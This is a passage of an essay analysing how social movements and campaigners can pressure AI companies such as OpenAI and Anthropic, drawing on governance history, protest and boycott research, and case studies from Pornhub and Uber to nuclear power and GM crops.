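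If enough founders leave, their special share will lapse and the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only about a third of the directors would then come up for election in any year, which would make a hostile takeover harder but also slow down outside shareholders who had organised to change the board.

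### OpenAI's board against its staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the whole business, and investors could not vote to remove it. On 17 November it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing. Their revolt restored Altman and forced most of the directors off the board.

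After the crisis, an outside law firm concluded that the board had fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of a concern about safety. This contradicts the common account that the board tried to stop a dangerous technology and lost to money. OpenAI hired the firm and published only a summary of its review, so some doubt is reasonable. Still, the finding fits the reason the board itself gave, and Gioino reports that former directors testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

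The episode is therefore poor evidence about how a company would respond to a safety warning, but it shows how little a board can do with legal authority alone. A company whose main asset is its staff can't carry out a decision that nearly all of them reject, particularly when a rich partner offers them the same work elsewhere. The board made its position worse by explaining so little. If it had shown the staff evidence that a model was dangerous, some of them might have taken its side.

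### Does the mission always drift?

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the crisis to argue that structures like these will fail. It begins with a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term *amoral drift* for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their theory, a company avoids some profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers shareholders a high price. A shareholder with a thousandth of a percent of the votes knows her choice won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and takes the money. Enough others do the same and the company changes hands. Boards can foresee this, so they adopt the harmful practice themselves to keep the share price high and bidders away.

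OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this by limiting their shareholders' power, but the chapter argues that the danger comes from other groups. Both companies depend on a small pool of researchers and a few suppliers of computing power, and both have given these groups a share in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They don't need votes to influence a company, because they can leave or withhold what it can't do without. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft used this leverage, or threatened to, in 2023. If the chapter is right, a board that campaigners win over may not be able to act.

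Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, have nearly the opposite worry, that mission guardians with too much power can harm both investors and their own cause. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever holdings from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories that Israel controls, where the directors had tried to stop sales. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

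Fried reads OpenAI's crisis the same way. The directors acted on their belief that Altman couldn't lead the company safely, and they lost their seats while he kept his. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic had the better design because its investors could dismiss the trustees, who would therefore "back off" before going too far. Tallarita fears much the same mechanism, but with founders and employees in place of investors. Either version is bad for campaigners, who would want the trustees to hold firm when everyone with money at stake objects.

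Both arguments rest on few cases. By Fried's count, only three companies have ever let guardians of a mission override investors in this way: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations control many more companies in Europe, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites research finding these companies fairly profitable and apparently good for society. They seem to keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. So whether a company drifts from its purpose may depend on details such as who sits on which board, and outsiders have had some success in changing those details at OpenAI.

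### How campaigners reached OpenAI through the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and usually only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce the directors' duties. Campaigners couldn't bring such a case, but they could petition the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

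In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. The charity would receive shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health and education. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been asking California to examine OpenAI's charitable status since January 2024. In early 2025, a coalition of California foundations, nonprofits and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In April, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

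OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The campaign wasn't the only pressure on the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing the plan by the end of 2024, and in February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the charity's control cheaply. But dozens of organisations and several well-known scientists told officials with many other duties that this case mattered, and that probably affected how far the officials pushed.

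OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October 2025 on conditions it had agreed with the two states. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power over the business's board. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, a much stricter rule than the balancing Delaware normally requires of a public benefit corporation. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation. It can order changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings.

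The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the business's board. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who has no vote on the business's board. The agreements have therefore affected who oversees OpenAI.

OpenAI can't drop these conditions without the states' consent, but the conditions govern who decides and on what grounds and don't determine the decision itself. The power to halt applies to the release of models, so a company could still train a dangerous system and use it internally, for instance to design its successor. People who want to ban recursive self-improvement therefore gained little from the agreement. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still makes the day-to-day decisions about whether a model is safe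 enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

The campaigners missed several of their other aims. Some wanted a foundation fully independent of the business, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried adds that Altman selected the current board, and doubts that the new rules constrain it much more than the old rules constrained the 2023 board.

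The charity also lost its claim to the largest profits. Early investors had agreed to cap their returns at up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the charity. If an investor's $10 million had grown to $3 billion, the charity would have received $2 billion of it. The reorganisation removed the cap, so the investor would now keep all $3 billion. The charity now has a 26% stake, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold. Whether that is fair compensation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI develops the kind of AI it says it is aiming for, the cap would probably have been worth far more to the charity than what it received.

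Musk, who had helped to fund the OpenAI nonprofit, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed that mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft, though he also owned a competitor, so his motives were open to question. California's attorney general declined to join the case, and a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The trial put former directors on the witness stand, which no petition had done. But few campaigners could afford such a case, and most have made no donations to OpenAI on which to base one, as Musk did.

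Appealing to the attorneys general works much less well at other companies. No charity controls Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, so no state official has the same authority to approve or refuse a change in their structure. Even at OpenAI, the states could loosen the conditions. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, if its structure kept it from getting a good price when it lists. Altman said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its listing, so the request may not come soon. Any request would go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected, so campaigners in those states can vote for or against them.

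## How can a movement move a private firm in which it has no vote?

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied a similar problem in the American civil rights movement. In 1960, black protesters in the segregated South had no say in how shops were run, and many could not vote in local elections. Some shops and towns gave in within months, while others held out for years. Luders explained the difference by comparing two costs.

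Whatever its owners think of the cause, a firm yields to a movement when it expects to lose less by doing what the movement demands (the *concession cost*) than by refusing and having the movement carry on (the *disruption cost*).

Students in Greensboro, North Carolina, began sitting at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's in February 1960. Other customers stayed away, and a manager estimated that the store lost about $200,000 and said the year's profits had halved. Serving black customers cost far less than that, and the store integrated its counter in July. Luders (2010) argues in *The Calculus of Compromise* that segregation was weaker than opinion in the South suggested, because most white people preferred it but few gained much from it.

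The two costs give four combinations. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the response that Luders predicts for each:

| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest costs little** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses firmly |
| **Protest costs a lot** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, talks and repression |

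A demand that an AI firm drop one surveillance customer belongs in the left-hand column, while a demand that it stop training larger models belongs in the right-hand column, because a year's halt could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in computing contracts alone. Even a very disruptive campaign for a halt would therefore tend only to make the firm waver, unless refusing would cost it more than halting.

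### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a pause in training would cost an AI firm $5 billion and a boycott would cost it $1 billion. The firm refuses to pause. Now suppose the campaign also creates a 25% chance of a law that would cost the firm $30 billion. That adds an expected cost of 0.25 × $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, to the $1 billion from the boycott. Refusing now costs $8.5 billion on average, which is more than the cost of pausing, so the firm agrees to pause.

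This assumes that pausing would end the threat of the law. If it only cut the chance from 25% to 15%, the firm would save $1 billion from the boycott and 0.10 × $30 billion from the law. That comes to $4 billion, which is less than the pause costs, so the firm would still refuse. In general, it gains by yielding only if

*C* < *B* + (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the pause, *B* is the cost of the boycott, *L* is the cost of the law, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the law if the firm refuses and if it yields. With these numbers, pausing has to reduce the chance of the law by more than 13 percentage points.

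One firm's pause may not prevent regulation if its rivals keep alarming legislators. A law that slowed every firm might also cost each of them less than pausing alone, because customers would have no faster rival to switch to. So an executive who asks for regulation while continuing to train models may be sincere.

### When the people in charge don't follow the arithmetic

Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's theory on Northern Ireland, where in 1968 a civil rights movement demanded fair housing and equal voting rights. William Craig, the minister responsible for the police, faced rising costs from the marches and from pressure in London, but threats from loyalist groups if he gave in. The theory predicts that he would waver. Instead, he banned marches, lost his place in the government, and kept opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory needs to count emotional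 and ideological costs as well as material ones.

This matters for companies that a few founders control. Shareholders will probably replace a hired chief executive who keeps choosing the more expensive option, but a founder with most of the votes can keep going. Such a founder might resist a campaign that costs more than a pause would, if they believe that AI will cure most diseases. They might also pause under much less pressure than the formula requires, if they believe AI could kill everyone. But once the theory counts beliefs as costs, it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, so it is more useful for finding a company's weak points than for predicting what the company will do.

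### What protests do to share prices

The disruption cost is hard to observe because companies rarely publish what a protest cost them. Brayden King, who studies management at Northwestern University, and the sociologist Sarah Soule looked for it in share prices. They studied 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they used 239 earlier trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then subtracted the expected return from the actual return around the protest to get the *abnormal return*.

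Over 26 trading days, from 20 before the protest to five after it, the shares did about 1.0% worse than expected. Over two days, the shortfall was 0.27%. Some of these protests coincided with other company news, such as earnings or lawsuits. Excluding those protests reduced the 26-day shortfall to 0.4%, so the 1.0% figure probably overstates the protests' effect.

The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Controlling for the protest's other features, returns were about four percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues and five and a half points lower when they raised consumer issues. King and Soule found no clear effect for environmental or moral issues, or for the number of protesters. The average protest drew only about 90 people, so the small crowds at AI protests are not unusual. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop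 in returns of a tenth of a point. The drop was smaller for companies that the newspaper had covered heavily in the previous year, perhaps because investors already knew about their problems.

These results suggest that campaigners who talk about jobs or about chatbots harming children will do better than those who talk about extinction. They also suggest that investors would learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from a protest, because both are among the most heavily covered companies in the world.

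### What boycotts do

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) covers 133 boycotts of listed companies, announced between 1990 and 2005, that at least one of five national newspapers reported. Some had several targets, which gave 177 usable cases. Shares fell by an average of 0.5% when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

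King distinguishes two ways a movement can hurt a company. *Market disruption* interferes with its sales, supplies or capital. *Mediated disruption* damages its reputation through a third party, usually the press. Large, formal organisations, street demonstrations and celebrity supporters each brought a boycott more coverage, but none of them made investors react more strongly when the boycott was first announced. Companies with spare resources had smaller initial falls in share price.

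Movements seem to influence firms mainly by threatening their reputations. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, partly because people buy out of habit and partly because many boycotters were never customers. King's earlier analysis of boycotts from the same years, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), found that companies conceded more often when media coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

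The success rate of one in four covers only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Baron (2003) suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the exceptions. But he also says that many companies change their policies in advance to avoid becoming a target, just as Congress rewrites bills that a president might veto. A count of boycotts would not include those concessions.

In many of the victories, the company also gave up little. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Halting training would be a much larger concession for an AI company, closer to Toyota having to stop making cars. A company can also publicise its good works instead of answering the complaint,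 which McDonnell and King describe as a way to dilute an accusation without refuting it.

### What carries over to a firm with no share price

When bad publicity lowers a listed company's share price, the fall shows the damage and adds to it, because executives lose money that day and shareholders have a reason to complain. OpenAI has no daily share price. Its value changes visibly only when it raises money or lets employees sell shares, so two weeks of bad press can pass before any investor has to estimate the damage. A scandal that lasts until the next funding round could cost the company much more.

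Movements can also reduce the sales of a firm whose shares aren't publicly traded. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Fruit of the Loom had no publicly traded shares of its own because Berkshire Hathaway owned all of it. Students persuaded nearly a hundred universities to end or suspend contracts for clothing from its Russell brand. In November 2009 the company agreed to open a new factory in Honduras and rehire about 1,200 workers. The students did not need to change millions of people's shopping habits because they could put pressure on a few large buyers who cared what students thought.

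Politicians can also distance themselves from a boycotted company. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study which found that, after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign donations, and the company received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and fewer government contracts. A private AI firm that sells to the government and lobbies over regulation is exposed to all three.

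### Do private firms behave worse than listed ones?

Campaigners often suspect that private companies behave worse because they disclose less and answer to fewer people. Shive and Forster (2019) ran the best-known test of this in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*. They matched American companies' accounts to Environmental Protection Agency records for 2007 to 2016, then compared public and private companies of similar size, debt and equipment in the same industry, state and year.

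Independent private companies emitted about a third less greenhouse gas than comparable listed ones. Among the large emitters in a separate federal programme, the gap was about 72%. Independent private companies were also less likely to incur environmental penalties. But private companies with a financial sponsor, such as a private equity fund, showed no clear difference from listed companies. Frontier AI firms have more in common with these sponsor-backed companies, since professional investors funded them in the hope of a profitable sale or listing.

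These results fit the theory of amoral drift, which predicts that scattered shareholders feel less responsible for what their company does. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* uses a simple calculation to predict nearly the opposite. Suppose a filter costs a company $1 million and gives everyone cleaner air. A shareholder who owns half the company pays $500,000 of that, while one who owns a thousandth pays $1,000 and gets the same air. The small shareholder should therefore be more willing to vote for the filter. The theories differ mainly over whether she votes that way or ignores her vote because it won't decide the outcome.

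Shive and Forster's evidence can't settle what this means for AI. Only about 11% of the companies in their emissions sample were private, and just 2.3% had a sponsor, so they could easily have missed a real difference in that group. Many of the independent companies were energy cooperatives, whose customers own them and may live near the power plant. Roddel reports in *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows* that Shive called it "a very tough question to answer in a general sample". Among listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards emitted less, so attentive oversight may matter at least as much as a listing. The data give no good reason to assume that private ownership by itself makes a company behave worse.

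They also don't show how private companies respond to an attack. Learning that requires individual cases. In the five that follow, campaigners reached the company through a rather different outsider each time.

### Pornhub and the card networks

MindGeek, which ran Pornhub and many other pornography sites, was an unusually closed company for its size. Bernd Bergmair, an Austrian businessman, owned most of it, and hardly anyone outside the company knew his name until journalists published it in 2020. Two executives in Montreal held most of the rest.

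Anyone could upload a video to Pornhub, and some of the videos showed the rape of children and adults. In 2020 Laila Mickelwait, then at the Christian anti-trafficking group Exodus Cry, ran a campaign called Traffickinghub, whose petition to shut the site down gathered more than two million signatures. On 4 December, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof told the stories of several victims and asked why Visa and Mastercard still served the site. Both stopped serving it on 10 December. Four days later, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, roughly ten million videos that made up most of its library.

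Visa and Mastercard gave up very little revenue. A card network keeps well under 1% of each payment. MindGeek's revenue was around $460 million a year, so even if all of it had come through Visa, Visa's share would have been less than $5 million. Visa's total revenue that year was $21.8 billion. But it faced possible lawsuits from victims and headlines that linked it to child abuse. By Luders's rule, the networks were easy to move. MindGeek depended on them for its paid subscriptions and could not easily replace them.

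The campaign had help from Kristof's column, which reached an audience that no petition could, and from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who pressed Mastercard's chief executive directly. Victims' lawsuits and a Canadian parliamentary inquiry kept up the pressure. The two Montreal executives resigned in 2022, and a new private equity firm bought the company in 2023. Pornhub survived on advertising, so those who wanted it closed failed. Performers who had broken no rules also lost income when the card networks withdrew. But the networks went on to demand more of the whole industry. From October 2021, Mastercard required banks to make sure that adult sites verified the age and identity of everyone shown.

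### Uber and its investors

At the start of 2017, Uber was the most valuable venture-backed company in the United States. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, held shares with ten votes each, and he and two allies could together command a majority of the votes. In late January, New York taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy airport to protest against President Trump's travel ban. Uber kept running and switched off its higher peak prices. Many people saw this as strike-breaking, and hundreds of thousands stopped using the service within days under the slogan #DeleteUber. On 2 February, Kalanick left a business council that advised Trump.

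That was an easy concession, and the larger change began with an insider. On 19 February, Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber two months before, published an account of sexual harassment there and of managers who had protected the man responsible. Google's self-driving car company sued Uber over trade secrets that same week. In March, reporters revealed that Uber had used software to hide its cars from officials. On 20 June, five investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, demanded Kalanick's resignation. They had about 40% of the votes, not enough to remove him, but he resigned that day.

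Uber's investors had leverage over Kalanick because the company needed money, not because of their votes. Uber had lost $2.8 billion in 2016 and would need to raise more money and eventually go public, both of which would be harder with Kalanick in charge and his main backers openly against him. Benchmark also had a stake worth billions of dollars to protect. In this case venture investors added to the pressure on the company because they thought the scandal was destroying the value of the shares they hoped to sell.

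However, the investors wanted a company that could go public, which limited what changed. Uber got a new chief executive and, in January 2018, ended its unequal voting shares. It continued to treat its drivers as contractors without the rights of employees. Many labour campaigners objected to this, but it kept Uber's costs low. Investors in an AI firm might likewise remove a chief executive whose behaviour threatened a share sale, but they would probably not ask the next one to stop training models.

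### Juul and the regulators

Juul Labs sold e-cigarettes in flavours such as mango and mint. Its founders and early investors controlled the company, and in December 2018 the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake. By then, many teenagers were using Juul's products. Earlier that year, three New York mothers had founded Parents Against Vaping E-cigarettes after one of them learned that a Juul representative had spoken at her son's school. They joined established health groups in pressing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Congress.

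In September 2018, the FDA threatened to take flavoured products off the market unless manufacturers acted within 60 days. Juul stopped supplying most of its flavours to shops in November. It stopped selling them online in October 2019 and stopped selling mint a few weeks later. States, school districts and thousands of individuals sued. Juul eventually agreed to pay the states alone more than $1 billion.

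Juul was private and had no share price, but Altria, a listed company that owned part of it, had to publish what it thought its stake was worth. By January 2020 Altria had written the stake down to $4.2 billion, a third of the purchase price. In 2023 it exchanged the stake, then worth about $250 million, for some intellectual property. When a listed company buys into a private one, outsiders can use these valuations to estimate how much trouble the private company is in. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could serve the same purpose.

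The parents' campaign was only part of the cause. Federal surveys had shown a steep rise in teenage vaping, which would have alarmed regulators anyway. In 2019 an outbreak of lung injuries frightened the public, though investigators traced most cases to illicit cannabis cartridges rather than Juul.

Teenagers also had alternatives. In early 2020 the FDA moved against flavoured cartridges like Juul's but left disposable e-cigarettes alone. The share of vaping high-school students who used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. This is *leakage*, the part of the effect of restricting one firm that is lost to faster growth elsewhere. The leakage was partial, since teenage vaping fell a long way in the following years. Juul avoided bankruptcy in 2022 when two early investors put in more money, and in 2025 the FDA authorised its tobacco and menthol products.

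### Purdue and the courts

Descendants of the brothers Mortimer and Raymond Sackler owned all of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Chen and Wittry (2026) use opioid marketing as an example of a practice whose social costs can far exceed a company's legal liabilities. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading the public about OxyContin's risk of addiction, and the company and three executives paid more than $600 million. Purdue kept promoting the drug for another decade.

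The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, founded the protest group PAIN in 2017. The Sacklers had no outside shareholders to embarrass, so Goldin targeted their reputation as arts patrons. In March 2018, the group threw pill bottles into the pool in the Metropolitan Museum's Sackler Wing. The Tate and the Guggenheim stopped taking the family's money in 2019. The Louvre removed the Sackler name that July, and the Metropolitan did the same in 2021.

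This hurt the family, but the courts affected the company much more. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, by which time states, cities and others had brought about 2,600 lawsuits. The Sacklers offered billions of dollars for protection from further claims. The Supreme Court rejected that deal in June 2024 because it would have bound victims who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a judge approved a new deal, under which the family pays up to $7 billion over 15 years and gives up the company, and a successor with a public purpose replaces it.

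Most of the lawsuits would probably have been filed without PAIN, since local governments were paying for the epidemic and had lawyers willing to work for a share of the winnings. Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018, before the museum protests began. But the protests made the owners famous, which may have made it harder for officials to treat them leniently.

The case shows how owners can limit their own disruption cost. In the decade after the guilty plea, the Sacklers withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue. Owners don't normally have to pay their company's debts, so money they have taken out is difficult to recover. If a practice could cause more harm than the company is worth, the owners would normally lose no more than the company's value, and the public would bear the rest. An AI company that caused a catastrophe would be an extreme example.

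### Character.AI and the families

Character.AI, the only AI company of the five, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a 2023 investment that valued it at $1 billion. In August 2024 its two founders moved to Google, which paid about $2.7 billion to hire them and license the company's technology. Character.AI used much of that money to buy out its investors before the first big lawsuit arrived that October.

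Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed that lawsuit. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. More families sued, state attorneys general investigated, and senators proposed to ban companion chatbots for minors. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By its own count, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could bear the loss, while the threat from courts and legislatures was growing. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases.

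Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also links the bankruptcy to the families' lawsuits.

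But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to the company's struggle to earn revenue. It had lost its founders, and running chatbots for millions of people who mostly don't pay is expensive. A richer company could have survived the same lawsuits, as Google did. The families very probably caused the ban on minors' chats, but the bankruptcy had several causes and might have happened without the families' involvement.

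Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company can keep running while it reorganises or looks for a buyer, so a filing of this kind does not necessarily shut a service down. According to Bot Mutiny, Character.AI told the court that it had filed "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", which suggests that it hoped to sell the business or parts of it.

### Blocked or redirected?

In these cases, private ownership mostly changed where campaigners applied pressure. They had no annual meeting to attend and no shares to sell, so they worked on outsiders that the company needed or could not ignore. This sometimes worked faster than shareholder votes do. Pornhub removed most of its videos ten days after a newspaper column. Change at Purdue was much slower, with twelve years between the guilty plea and the bankruptcy.

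But all five cases are famous because the pressure had some effect, and a list of private companies that ignored their critics would be longer and harder to compile. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked at 43 disputes over AI systems, also chosen from well-documented cases, and found that success was often partial or reversible. One case is Clearview AI, a private company that built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. European regulators fined it tens of millions of euros, but it has no office or assets in the European Union and did not comply. In Illinois, where a privacy law lets people sue, the American Civil Liberties Union won a settlement in 2022 that stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private companies across the United States. Clearview had the same owners in both disputes,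 but only the American court could enforce a decision against it.

Luders's rule applies to these third parties as well. Visa could drop Pornhub and lose almost nothing. Google and Amazon rent computing to Anthropic and own part of it, so they would lose far more by cutting it off over safety. The outsiders with the most power over frontier AI firms therefore have some of the strongest reasons not to use it when the demand is to halt training. They have much less reason to protect a particular product that harms children or an embarrassing customer. Courts and legislatures don't lose revenue when training stops, so they are more promising routes to a halt, though usually much slower.

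## What do past movements against powerful industries show?

Campaigners who rely on courts and legislatures often wait a long time. Opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops, tobacco and nuclear weapons all faced industries with more money and better political connections. Each campaign was followed by some binding result, which took between three years and almost three decades. But outside events and conditions also helped each one, such as rising costs, an accident, leaked documents or a new government, and it is often hard to tell how much the movement contributed.

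### Nuclear power in the United States

Investor-owned utilities ordered most American nuclear reactors, mainly from Westinghouse, General Electric and two smaller manufacturers. The federal government had created the industry and in 1957 limited companies' liability for accidents. Opponents began fighting individual plants in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s many wanted no new reactors.

Judged by reactor orders and cancellations, the US movement against nuclear power did very well. Utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, including every one they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. They ordered no more for three decades after 1978.

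The timing makes it hard to credit the protests, though. Reactor orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975. The mass occupation of a building site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested 1,414 people, came in 1977, and the accident at Three Mile Island came in 1979. The bigger change was in demand. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never appeared. The 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 also cost about three times their original estimates on average.

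Opponents caused some of that cost. In 1971 they won a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to review environmental effects properly, which held up licences across the country. Delay is expensive for a company that builds with borrowed money. A utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 10% owes another $200 million after one year's delay and $420 million after two, before it has sold any electricity. So a lawsuit could hurt a utility even if the utility won. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988, with one reactor finished but idle and the other cancelled.

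Opponents of nuclear power won victories in two places that economics alone probably wouldn't have produced. In 1976, California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, which it still hasn't done. On Long Island, the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, and a finished reactor that had cost more than $5 billion never went into commercial service. The movement made it much harder for reactor orders to recover, though it probably didn't cause their collapse.

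### Germany, and a failure in France

West Germany's utilities had both private and public investors. At RWE, the largest, towns and counties held shares with extra votes, which let them control the company with a minority of its capital. The main parties and most unions supported nuclear power. In February 1975, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. A court stopped construction two years later, and the plant was never built.

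Stopping the national programme took much longer, and activists succeeded through a new political party. They helped to found the Greens in 1980, and the party entered parliament in 1983 and joined the federal government in 1998. In 2002, 27 years after Wyhl, a law capped the electricity that each reactor could still produce. Angela Merkel's government loosened the limits in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and closed eight reactors within months. The last three shut in April 2023.

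Fukushima explains when Germany decided to phase out nuclear power better than it explains why, since France kept its reactors running after the same accident. Sociology Lens' *Movements against nuclear power* reports that France had 58 reactors and Germany had 17 at about that time.

In July 1977 tens of thousands of opponents of nuclear power in France marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed one man. But the state owned the national utility, Électricité de France, and both the Gaullists and the Communists supported its nuclear programme. After the Socialist François Mitterrand became president in 1981, he cancelled a plant planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local people had resisted for years. The rest of the programme shrank only slightly, and Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* attributes that cut to a forecast surplus of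 electricity rather than to the protests.

Kolb compared anti-nuclear movements in 18 rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He estimated the share of planned reactors that each country never built or had to close, and checked which features of the country went with a high share. He chose this measure over a count of reactors because a country may have few of them without anyone having opposed more. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada 12%, yet the Swiss movement had achieved far more relative to what each industry had planned.

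In one study of movements against nuclear power, a movement's strength, measured by local resistance and mass protest, had no significant correlation with the outcome. Division among political leaders had the strongest correlation. Hostile public opinion also mattered, as did whether the country already had nuclear power. Movements did best in places such as Denmark, Ireland and Norway, where they only had to prevent a first reactor from being built. Once a government had spent heavily on nuclear power, opponents could mostly just obstruct its plans. This worked better in countries with more ways to challenge the government, such as strong courts, regional governments and referendums. Germany and the United States had many of these, while France and Britain had few.

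These results are tentative because they cover only eighteen countries and the favourable conditions tended to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The countries without reactors, for example, were also small and had divided leaders and hostile publics. Kolb's measure also counts a cancelled reactor as a success whatever the reason for the cancellation, which makes the American movement look more successful than it was. Even so, the results suggest that AI campaigners should worry less about small crowds and more about sunk costs. Anthropic alone had about $900 billion of purchase and lease commitments by November.

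### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The companies that wanted to sell genetically modified (GM) seed in Europe were large and mostly publicly traded, including Monsanto from the United States, Novartis from Switzerland and Zeneca from Britain. The European Commission supported them, presenting the crops as good for the environment and essential for competitiveness. According to *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, this gave protesters a better target, because they could attack GM food as a symbol of free-market policy in general.

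Greenpeace and others protested when shipments of unlabelled GM soybeans from America reached European ports in late 1996. Some campaigners wanted labels and others wanted a ban. Shoppers had been willing to buy GM food earlier that year, when two British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well.

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food made progress by putting pressure on supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and nearly all its large competitors had done the same by the end of 1999. The supermarkets lost very little by switching, since conventional soya was available and the main benefits of the new crops went to farmers. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman cites the structure of the industry as a main reason the movement succeeded. Sentience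 Institute, which studies social movements, similarly concludes that advocates can affect a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power than sellers. Monsanto's crops reached millions of shoppers through a few supermarket chains, and each chain was afraid of losing customers to the others.

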